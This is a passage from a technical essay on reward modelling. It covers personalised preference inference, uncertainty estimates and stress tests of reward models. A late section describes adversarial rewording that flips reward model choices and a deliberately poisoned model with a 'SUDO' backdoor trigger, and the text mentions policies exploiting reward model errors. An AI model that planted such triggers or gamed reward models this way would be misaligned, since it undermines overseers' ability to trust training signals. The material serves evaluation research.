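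Their own method reached 95.1%. It treats each comparison as a noisy estimate of the person's tastes, gives more weight to the more precise ones, and uses a prior with several clusters of users. Replacing that prior with a single normal distribution lowered overall accuracy from 95.3% to 91.7%, which fits the two-camps calculation above. For real people in PRISM, the method beat the pooled model by only 1.4 points on new users.

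Adjusting too many parameters to fit a few labels can damage what the shared model has already learned. In Marta, Holk and colleagues' *FLoRA* (2025), a simulated robot that could already close a drawer received 200 comparisons favouring an approach from the right. Retraining the whole reward model on these comparisons made the robot avoid the left side but also made it worse at closing the drawer. Training a small add-on while leaving the original model unchanged largely prevented this.

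Another common approach puts a person's past comparisons into the language model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, reversed the labels on those comparisons to describe someone with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. This can be reasonable, because under partial pooling a few reversed labels shouldn't overturn a preference that nearly everyone shares. But in two of the three datasets a pooled model did no better than guessing, so it had apparently found no shared preference. In one of those two, a 0.5-billion-parameter model with past comparisons in its prompt scored 53%, while Wang and colleagues' alternative, which uses the comparisons to update some of the model's weights, scored 75%. The users were simulated, and both models tested were small. Larger models may use such prompts better.

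These results are weak evidence about people unlike those in training. The new users in Cai and colleagues' experiments were a random half of the same pool, and Xu and colleagues' simulated users all came from the same distribution. The nearest evidence is the accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users in PRISM, which Cai and colleagues report as 37.9%, well below chance. Some of that shortfall must be luck, because each person had few test comparisons. If a model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. A convincing test would hold out a whole group from training, such as all the paramedics, and collect enough comparisons from each member to separate unusual tastes from noise.

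### The stereotyping objection

Developers who use group membership to predict what individuals want may stereotype them. Suppose the developer now knows that paramedics choose the more detailed answer 30% of the time and gives each paramedic a Beta(6, 14) prior. One paramedic chooses the more detailed answer in 8 of 10 comparisons. Her estimated probability of choosing detail is (6 + 8)/30 = 0.47, so the assistant keeps giving her brief answers. Someone with the population's prior who made the same choices would get an estimate of 0.67. The difference comes entirely from other people's choices, and she could reasonably object to that even if the method is more accurate on average.

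Average accuracy can hide this problem. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) tested seven language models and found that a demographic profile of the user raised average accuracy for five of them, by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement came entirely from making the answers for members of a group more alike. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models inferred things about a user that the evidence didn't support. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for users who defied one, and it was higher for the first group in all 12 models. But most of the unsupported inferences were fabrications, and stereotypes accounted for only 12.7 percentage points of the first rate and 7.6 of the second.

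One reply is that ignoring groups doesn't treat people as individuals either. A pooled model assumes that everyone shares the majority's preferences, which would be wrong for the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Leaving out group labels also may not prevent group-based inference. *DAIQ* (2025) found that when three language models received a question with no information about the user, their answers were slightly but consistently closer to those they gave for the gender they inferred from the question.

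Defenders of group priors can also point out that a prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After 40 comparisons with the same 80% preference for detail, the paramedic's estimate would be 0.63 and the other user's 0.73. *Alignment by Stereotyping* found that real conversation history partly offset the stereotyping, most of all where the stereotyping was worst. But this doesn't help people who have made only a few choices, for whom developers most want a prior.

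A developer can also base the prior on less objectionable traits. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) infers people's information needs, interests and personalities, and avoids protected attributes such as race to limit stereotyping. This seems better, since needing short answers during an emergency call is a reason for brevity, while being a paramedic is only a clue that someone has that need. Such traits can still act as proxies for group membership, so their use needs checking. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) found no visible bias in performance between demographic groups, but results varied more for rarer attributes, where an average over few people could easily miss a bias. *Alignment by Stereotyping* recommends judging personalisation by how well it preserves differences between individuals. For the paramedic, that means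 checking predictions about her against her later choices, and asking her directly whether she wants more detail.

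## Estimating the uncertainty of an inferred preference

The fitted weight on caution would be 1.10 whether 3 of 4 people or 3,000 of 4,000 chose the more cautious answer. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to estimate how far the weight could be from its true value. The simplest estimate is the standard error. When the two answers in each comparison differ by one unit of a single feature, the standard error is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the share of people who chose the answer with more of the feature.

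| Feature | Comparisons | Weight | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (detail) | 400 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.21 to 0.61 |
| B (caution) | 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | −1.16 to 3.36 |

People almost certainly like detail, but they might dislike caution, or nearly all of them might want it. The earlier prediction was that two in three people would prefer an extra unit of caution to an extra unit of detail, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 17% to 95%.

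These intervals assume normally distributed errors, which is a poor approximation with four labels. As a share of people, the interval for caution runs from 24% to 97%, while the exact interval, calculated directly from binomial probabilities, runs from 19% to 99%. The exact interval corresponds to weights from −1.42 to 5.06, so the normal approximation leaves out many of the largest plausible weights.

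Another approach when comparisons are few is to count wins and losses. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) give each option a Beta distribution that narrows as people compare it more often, in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*. With a uniform prior, three wins and one loss give Beta(4, 2), whose 95% interval is 28% to 95%. Where hardly any option appears twice, they train a neural network to estimate the two Beta parameters, so the counts are extrapolations too where data are sparse.

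### Small margins and missing data

A predicted probability near 50% is not a reliable sign that data are missing. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates from ETH Zurich, classes closeness to 50% separately from the other methods because it doesn't model uncertainty about the reward. In the running example, this method picks out the prediction for detail (60%), although the one for caution (75%) is much less certain.

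The variance of a choice can be split into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) over the plausible weights + variance of p over the plausible weights.

The first part is disagreement or noise in the judgements, and the second is epistemic uncertainty. With the standard normal prior from earlier, the average prediction is 60% for detail and 61% for caution, and the total variance is 0.24 for both. The epistemic part is about forty times as large for caution (0.024) as for detail (0.0006). The predicted probabilities don't show this difference because they are nearly the same.

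Some reward models, such as those trained with distributional preference learning, output a mean and a variance for each answer. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, notes that this variance captures randomness in the data, whereas Bayesian reward models capture the model's lack of knowledge. It describes the Bayesian models as generally more robust on unfamiliar inputs.

### A Bayesian linear head

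The Laplace approximation extends the standard error to many weights at once. It starts from the weights that fit best under a normal prior and measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from them. The matrix of these curvatures is the Hessian,

H = Σ p(1 − p) × (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers, p is the predicted probability of the choice, and λ is one divided by the prior's variance. The approximation treats the weights as normally distributed with covariance H⁻¹. The uncertainty of the score for an answer with features z is then

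u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

In the running example with the standard normal prior, the diagonal entries of H are 97.1 and 1.94, so u is 0.10 for one unit of detail and 0.72 for one unit of caution. The prior accounts for the drop in u for caution from 1.15 to 0.72.

This method also detects features that occur together. Suppose again that the more detailed answer in all 400 comparisons also contained one more unit of caution, and that there are no other labels. Then u is 0.10 when one answer has an extra unit of both features, but 1.41 when one has an extra unit of caution and the other an extra unit of detail, the same as before any labelling.

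Computing H for a whole language model is impractical because its size grows with the square of the number of parameters and computing it requires a full pass over the data (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*). Cercola et al. therefore compute it only for the last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their small model. For a last layer with 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, which is easily manageable, whereas for all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹.

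However, u measures only uncertainty about the last layer's weights, not about the features. If the network computes nearly the same features for an answer that recommends 5 milligrams and one that recommends 50, u for the difference between them is close to zero. The model then scores the two answers as almost equally good, with almost no estimated uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* also follows earlier work in leaving out the factor p(1 − p), because it would have to be recalculated whenever the weights change. This makes near-unanimous comparisons look far more informative about the size of the gap than they are. If one answer wins 99 of 100 comparisons with another, the standard error of the gap is about 1.0, but leaving out both the factor and the prior gives 0.1. A pair that splits 50 to 50 also gets 0.1, though its true standard error is 0.2.

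A developer who compares the intervals of two separate scores can also overestimate the uncertainty of the gap between them. Suppose that two answers each contain five units of caution and differ by one unit of detail. The uncertainty from caution alone is about 3.6 for each score, so their intervals overlap heavily. But the caution cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, and the uncertainty of the gap is only 0.10. The developer can calculate this uncertainty by putting the difference between the two answers' features into the formula for u.

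### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of K reward models trained on the same task. Its score for an answer is the mean of the members' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation,

u = √(Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1)).

The K members of an ensemble can be complete models, but training and scoring then take K times as much compute as for a single model. Members can use less compute by sharing one model and each adding their own adapter, a small set of extra weights. Sharing everything except a small output network, or head, takes the least compute because the language model has to process each answer only once.

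Developers must centre the scores before comparing ensemble members. Training on comparisons leaves a constant in each question's scores undetermined, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this constant can differ between members. Suppose one member scores two answers 5.0 and 6.1, and another scores them −5.0 and −3.9. They agree that the gap is 1.1, but the standard deviation of each answer's score is about 7. The differing constants also make the minimum or median across members meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls the average of each compared pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that developers often overlook centring. Developers can also subtract each member's score for a fixed baseline answer to the same question, which removes the constant even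 on unfamiliar questions.

Monte Carlo dropout uses one model to imitate an ensemble. It switches off random parts of the network, scores the answer, repeats this many times and uses the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty estimate. Only one model needs training, and if dropout affects only the last layer, the repeated scoring takes little compute.

The results depend on what makes the members differ. The next table shows several versions for the linear model in the running example, all with a standard normal prior or the equivalent penalty. The last column is for a feature that never varied in the data.

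| Method | Detail (400 labels) | Caution (4 labels) | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with different random starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble with resampled labels | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Ensemble with resampled labels, each member pulled towards its own random start | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dropout of 10% of features | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1 |

In the first row, every member finds the same best weights wherever it starts, so four labels look as reliable as 400. Neural networks do reach different weights from different starting points, so this row exaggerates the problem, but it shows why different seeds alone may produce too little disagreement. With resampling, each member draws its labels at random from the original ones, with repeats. That helps for caution, but when a feature has no labels there is nothing to resample, and the penalty pulls every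 member's weight for it to zero, so the members agree perfectly despite having no evidence.

The method in the third row avoids this with a penalty that pulls each member towards its own random starting weights instead of zero. Where labels are scarce, the members stay near their different starting points and disagree. *RewardUQ* includes such a penalty in its ensembles to keep the members diverse.

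Dropout fails differently because, in a linear model, its standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the weight, however many labels there are. If dropout switches off 10% of features, that fraction is a third. The standard deviation for detail would still be about 0.13 after four million labels, and a feature with no labels would have a standard deviation of zero because its weight is zero. Real networks are more complicated, but the width of the estimates still depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

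### Gaussian processes

The Gaussian process from the earlier example also gives an estimate of uncertainty, which grows as an answer gets further from the labelled ones, up to a limit set by the prior. The table compares the Gaussian process with the Bayesian linear model. For each, it lists the estimated gap between an answer with the given amount of caution and one with none, the standard deviation of that gap, and the implied chance that people prefer the more cautious answer on balance.

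| Units of caution | Linear: gap | Linear: chance gap is positive | Gaussian process: gap | Gaussian process: chance gap is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 ± 0.72 | 76% | 0.50 ± 0.72 | 76% |
| 2 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 76% | 0.56 ± 1.3 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.5 ± 3.6 | 76% | 0.25 ± 1.6 | 56% |

As answers move further from the training data in one direction, a linear model's estimate of the preference grows along with its uncertainty. It therefore assigns the same probability to people preferring five units of caution to none as to their preferring one unit to none, even though the training comparisons include no answer with more than one unit. A Gaussian process becomes less certain of both the direction and the size of the preference. But its uncertainty estimates depend on the length scale, and on answers with similar features deserving similar scores. It is no safer than a linear model when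 two answers have nearly the same features but one recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other 50.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Cercola and colleagues note that it grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight. They used simulated comparisons to search for the minimum of a mathematical function. With two variables, the Gaussian process method processed about 850 comparisons in ten hours, and with ten variables it ran out of memory after 650. The software probably caused the memory failure, because a matrix with a row and column for each of 1,300 compared options takes only about 14 megabytes. For the 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, though, such a matrix would need about 120 gigabytes. Approximations can reduce this, and a developer could also fit a Gaussian process to a small set of comparisons from the region that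 matters.

### Quantile and conformal intervals

A reward model can also predict a range of ratings directly. In quantile regression, the model learns, for example, the ratings below which 10% and 90% of judgements fall. Conformal prediction then uses held-out data to correct the width of such ranges.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, combine the two in a method called UARM. Their model outputs quantiles that divide the possible ratings into slices, each of which should contain the same share of judgements. For each held-out answer, they count how many neighbouring slices they need to cover the true rating, taking the narrowest block for each number of slices. They then pick the number of slices that covers just over 90% of the held-out ratings and use it for every new answer. With 99 held-out ratings, this is the 90th smallest count.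 The method needs one model and some data set aside for calibration (20% of the training set in their experiments).

One experiment compared UARM with other methods on three datasets of numerical ratings. It measured each method's mean squared error on the half of the test answers for which its confidence was highest. The first row gives the error on a random half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
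|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 0.545 | 1.150 | 0.141 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| CLEAR | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.060 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Split conformal prediction does little better than choosing at random. In its basic form, it gives every answer an interval of the same width, so the widths can't be used to rank the answers. CLEAR, which estimates noise and epistemic uncertainty together, is the closest overall competitor among the interval methods.

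A method can lower its error in this test by selecting answers whose ratings are easy to predict. On HelpSteer, dropout's error is 28% lower on the half it selects than on a random half, but its predictions explain hardly more of the variance (0.369 versus 0.357), so the ratings in the selected half must be more alike. UARM explains 0.543 of the variance on HelpSteer and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so its advantage isn't just an effect of selection. But the methods may also differ in their point predictions, and the table doesn't show how often the intervals contained the true rating.

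Conformal prediction guarantees that a new answer's true rating falls within the interval at least 90% of the time, averaged over all answers, provided that new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Average coverage can meet this guarantee even if the intervals always miss the true rating where data are sparse. Suppose that intervals cover 91% of answers whose quality depends on detail and none of those whose quality depends on caution. If 400 in every 404 answers are of the first kind, overall coverage is still 90%. When the health service adopts the model and half the answers are of the second kind, coverage falls to about 46%. This does not violate the guarantee, because the distribution of answers has changed.

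Pan and colleagues also prove the stronger result that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every kind of answer as the held-out set grows. But the proof assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones, which a developer can't rely on where data are sparse. The researchers acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training may make the intervals less reliable. They claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the reward model, but all their reported experiments are offline tests of reward prediction.

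Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known shift by weighting each held-out answer by its density ratio. This restores the average coverage guarantee if the ratios are correct and finite. In language-model training the ratios can reach billions, so one or two held-out answers could determine the interval. No weighting helps outside the support of the held-out data. The weighted method had little shift to correct in the table's results, because the test answers came from the datasets' own test sets.

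The width of an interval is also an unreliable sign of sparse data. An answer that divides raters gets a wide interval even with thousands of ratings, because the interval has to cover the disagreement. For an unfamiliar answer, the network extrapolates the quantiles, and nothing in the training makes them spread apart, so the interval can be narrow. The method needs ratings to check the intervals against, so it doesn't apply directly to datasets that contain only comparisons.

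### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* tests four methods with the same procedure: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of 8 adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The dropout method trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which this training has changed the answer's probability, plus a constant for each question.

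Each method was trained on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, one from the Skywork project with about 77,000 comparisons, and one from the Tulu 3 project with about 273,000. Some runs started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout required too much compute to run on models above 4 billion parameters. All results are for RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

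The main measure is a ranking score. It counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' score intervals don't overlap. If a is the model's accuracy, the score is

(share confident and right) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (share confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

Suppose a model orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 40 of the correctly ordered pairs and 2 of the incorrectly ordered ones. Its score is 40/84 − 2/36 = 0.42. If its intervals had zero width, it would be confident about every pair and score 0.40. A model with zero-width intervals and 90% accuracy would score 0.62. Better predictions can therefore raise the score more than better uncertainty estimates, and *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score involves such trade-offs.

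The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The size and type of the starting model mattered most. The linear head and the ensemble of heads, which both leave the language model unchanged, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence. It concludes that most earlier studies, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better by starting from a reward model.

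The Skywork models' advantage came from both higher accuracy and a better balance of confident right and confident wrong predictions. But u is harder to interpret for these models, because the Hessian includes only the comparisons from the final stage of training, not the 26 million that shaped the features. A region with few comparisons in the final dataset may have had many in the earlier data, or the earlier data may have introduced an error that u doesn't reflect.

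*RewardUQ* also measures calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If people choose the first answer in 70% of the pairs for which a model predicts 70%, the model is well calibrated for those pairs. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins and averages the differences between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. A second measure does the same for upper and lower limits, but counts only violations, such as an observed frequency below the lower limit.

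For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, the first error was below 0.1 and the second below 0.01 with all four methods. Across the wider set of results, the main exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model, whose limits were much less reliable. The low errors are only mildly reassuring, because limits of 0% and 100% always pass the second test and both measures are averages, which can hide large individual errors. In the running example, if people were indifferent to caution, the prediction of 75% would be wrong by 25 percentage points but would add only 0.0025 to the expected calibration error.

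The study deliberately did not test whether better estimates lead to better policies, because policy training would have made the results harder to interpret. The reported scores are averages over RewardBench's categories, so they also don't show whether uncertainty was higher where training data were sparse.

### When ensemble members are wrong together

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement indicates error. They trained a reward model on a large set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions, so they knew the right probability for every pair.

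The rank correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and the error was only 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 means that if we pick two predictions at random, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't imply that we can tell which of a model's predictions are wrong.

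Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing pairs with predicted preferences near 50% didn't help either, probably because people's judgements on many of those pairs were very noisy. The models were small by current standards (mostly 417 million parameters), and the experiments covered only one task. A 2017 study found that a similar method helped in about three quarters of its robotics and Atari tasks, but its networks were trained from scratch.

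The likely explanation is that all of Gleave and Irving's ensemble members started from the same pretrained language model. If each member's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 1 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.3, members will disagree by about 0.3, while the ensemble's average will typically be wrong by about 1. Adding members averages out the individual parts but doesn't reduce the shared part. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that the reward's error is no larger than some function of the estimated uncertainty. A shared error can break that assumption because it doesn't increase the disagreement between members.

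To measure the effect of pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size, and trained five reward models from each. For a given task and size, the accuracy of the 25 reward models on ordinary validation data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two reward models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time. Reward models from the same run made the same choice more often, and they gave each other's top choices higher scores than models from other runs did. An ensemble built from one pretrained model would therefore have missed much of this uncertainty.

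Separate pretraining didn't remove all shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against five separately pretrained models, about half its answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. They explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that dropout has the same weakness and suggest investigating Gaussian processes and weighted conformal prediction, which explicitly represent distance from the data.

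Members from different model families should share fewer errors, given the differences that Christian and colleagues found between Gemma- and Llama-based reward models. They would still share the preference labels and probably much of their pretraining text. To check for false agreement, a developer can calculate u from the Hessian for the same pairs of answers. If the members agree but u is large, their agreement comes mostly from shared assumptions, as with caution in the first row of the ensemble table.

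## Testing inferred preferences on cases unlike the training data

An uncertainty estimate depends on some of the same assumptions as the score, so a developer also needs to compare the scores with new human judgements. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can miss errors in thin regions, because those comparisons have the same mix as the training data. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time in thin regions and 80% of the time elsewhere. If 1% of the held-out comparisons come from thin regions, its overall accuracy is 79.7%. Detecting the 0.3-point difference would take about 140,000 labels, even if the developer already knew that accuracy should be 80%. At a health service where half the cases fall in thin regions, the same model would be right only 65% of the time.

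### A stratified test

A stratified test divides the target cases into groups, called strata, and measures accuracy in each. The developer collects pairs of answers from the target distribution and ranks them by how well the existing comparisons cover them. If the model has a linear last layer, the developer can rank the pairs by u, the uncertainty of the gap between the two answers. Distance from the nearest compared pair is a cruder substitute. The developer then divides the ranking into strata, such as the worst-covered 1%, the next 9% and the remaining 90%, and draws the same number of pairs at random from each. People label these pairs without seeing the model's scores. To calculate overall accuracy on the target, the developer weights each stratum's accuracy by its share of the target cases.

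The number of labels needed depends on how far the model's accuracy is from the 50% expected from guessing. The table uses the normal approximation for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, so the test detects a real difference four times in five.

| True accuracy in the stratum | Labels needed to tell it from chance |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Labeling 194 cases in each of three strata takes 582 labels. A random sample would need about 19,400 labels to include 194 cases from the worst-covered 1%. But beating chance is a weak standard, and showing that accuracy is lower in one stratum than in another takes more labels. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 80% takes about 294 in each stratum.

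Disagreement between people further increases the number of labels needed. In the studies of summaries and model answers mentioned earlier, two people agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If all comparisons are equally hard, each person then matches the majority view about 84% of the time. A model that matches the majority view 60% of the time will match a single person's label only 57% of the time, and distinguishing that from chance takes about 425 labels. Asking three people about each pair reduces the number of pairs to about 263 but raises the number of labels to almost 800. Labeling more pairs once therefore takes fewer labels, but repeating some pairs is still worthwhile, because accuracy near 50% may mean that people are evenly split and there is no majority view for the model to match.

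Ranking by u will miss some of the cases that matter, such as medical answers that differ only in the dose. The developer should therefore add strata based on subject matter, such as questions about doses or questions from paramedics.

Averages across domains can hide large differences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in six domains, most of which require picking the one correct answer out of four. The best model averaged 84.1%, scoring 98.4% on recognising answers that stay on topic and 66.3% on checking precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Another model averaged 76.7% but scored 37.2% on precise instructions, where guessing would give 25%. The weak domains may matter more than the average. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations, which focus on a reward model's shortcomings,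 predict later performance better than averages do.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Developers can roughly estimate how well a reward model transfers, without paying for labels, by testing it on a public dataset it was not trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, using nothing from the test dataset for training or tuning. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the helpfulness datasets, after training on each dataset's own labels.

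| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpfulness half) | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness half) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

An ordinary held-out test gives only the figures on the diagonal. By those figures, the model trained on HelpSteer3 looks like the best of the three, but it is the worst on HH-RLHF. This fits earlier results from Pukdee and colleagues, whose rewards were less accurate on UltraFeedback when they came from other datasets.

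Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from a dataset's own labels and then labels more comparisons for a larger model. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The larger model, or student, is often more accurate than its small teacher, and Le and colleagues wanted to know whether that gain carries over to other datasets.

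The student's advantage over its teacher sometimes disappeared on unfamiliar data. A Llama student trained on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A variant that encourages confident predictions gained 3.3 points on HH-RLHF and lost 0.3 on RAIL. But with the standard method, the student beat its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset in 22 of 24 cases, although some of the differences were within the noise between runs.

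The fall in absolute accuracy was the larger problem. On unfamiliar datasets, the students scored an average of 6.4 points below a model of the same size trained on the test dataset's own labels. Weak labels accounted for only 1.2 of those points. The other 5.2 remained even when the larger model learned from the original labels of its own training dataset.

That 5.2-point average combines a loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness with one of 2.0 for harmlessness, calculated from the accuracies that Le and colleagues report. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other two harmlessness datasets scored 3 to 7 points higher than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Training on a different dataset therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, and a developer should compare a transferred model with one trained for the test dataset before blaming a low score on the transfer.

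Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal features move away from those of the original language model. For a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as training on HelpSteer3's own labels. Even with the penalty, the Qwen student scored 56.8% on the same transfer, below its teacher's 59.4%.

Sparse training data can't explain all of these losses. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, compared with 56 in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, so a model trained on one has seen few answers like those in the other. But the datasets also differ in who judged the answers and by what standards, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. Some apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about what makes an answer better. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate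 these causes. A stratified test can largely separate them, because the same people label every stratum under the same instructions.

### Rewording the answers

A reward model should make the same choice when someone rewords the answers without changing what they mean. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests four models on pairs of answers that they initially ranked correctly. For each pair, a program found the five tokens in each answer that most affected the model's scores, and GPT-4o, instructed to preserve the meaning, reworded the text at those positions. The program repeated this for up to 15 rounds, stopping early if the model's choice flipped.

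Another test kept the original text of both answers but added a warning to the better one and an endorsement to the worse one. The program tried five such pairs of phrases. The table shows how many choices each test flipped on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.

| Reward model | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 41.0% | 36.0% |
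| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B, trained for safety | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| A deliberately poisoned 7-billion-parameter model | 30.7% | 26.6% |

These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording would change a choice. The edits may also have changed the quality of the answers. One answer to a user who enjoys getting drunk begins with "Wow" after rewording, which some people may find less considerate. A warning that an answer may be harmful or misleading also gives readers a reason to trust it less. On a set of factual questions, rewording flipped 60% to 64% of choices for the three models that weren't poisoned, but these models had ordered only 14% to 28% of the pairs correctly before rewording. The flips therefore concern an unusual minority of pairs.

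The same study looks for the cause inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activations into a long list of features (16,384 here), only a few of which are active at a time. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a small classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% using the raw activations, which is about the same as guessing. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, accuracy with the sparse features fell to 72.5%, so the classifier had probably also learned some patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing.

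Repairing the choices was harder than detecting the changes. One method learns a correction to the score from the sparse features. On the Llama-based Skywork model, it restored 81.3% of the choices that added phrases had flipped, but only 20.5% of those that rewording had flipped. Another method suppresses the 200 features that the edits activate most. It restored 29.5% of the choices flipped by rewording, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 5.6 points. On the poisoned model, it restored 35.4% of the choices flipped by rewording, while suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%, so the method had apparently not found the features responsible for the flips.

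Frequent flips are a sign of unreliable inference, because the model's choice depends on wording that people would presumably ignore. But they don't prove that the data were thin, since the Skywork models learned from about 26 million preference pairs and still failed often. The poisoned model failed because it had plenty of bad data. A tenth of its training examples taught it to reverse its preference after the word "SUDO", and inserting that word flipped 92.5% of its choices. However, the study doesn't rule out that the reworded answers lie in regions where training data are sparse.

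A stable choice can also rest on almost no data. In the running example, rewording an answer doesn't change the linear model's score if the amounts of detail and caution stay the same, but the weight on caution still comes from four labels. To test whether sparse data contribute to instability, a developer can compare flip rates between well-covered and poorly covered strata. The pairs compared should have similar score gaps, because choices flip easily in any stratum when the gap is small.

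### Other languages

Reward models still do worse outside English, according to *mR3* (2025). In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), a reward derived from an English-trained model was right 71% of the time in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish, all languages with plenty of training text. The usual multilingual test of reward models covers 23 languages, but none of them counts as low-resource, according to *Lost in Translation* (2026). That paper's own test, for models that judge images as well as text, adds Bengali and Kazakh.

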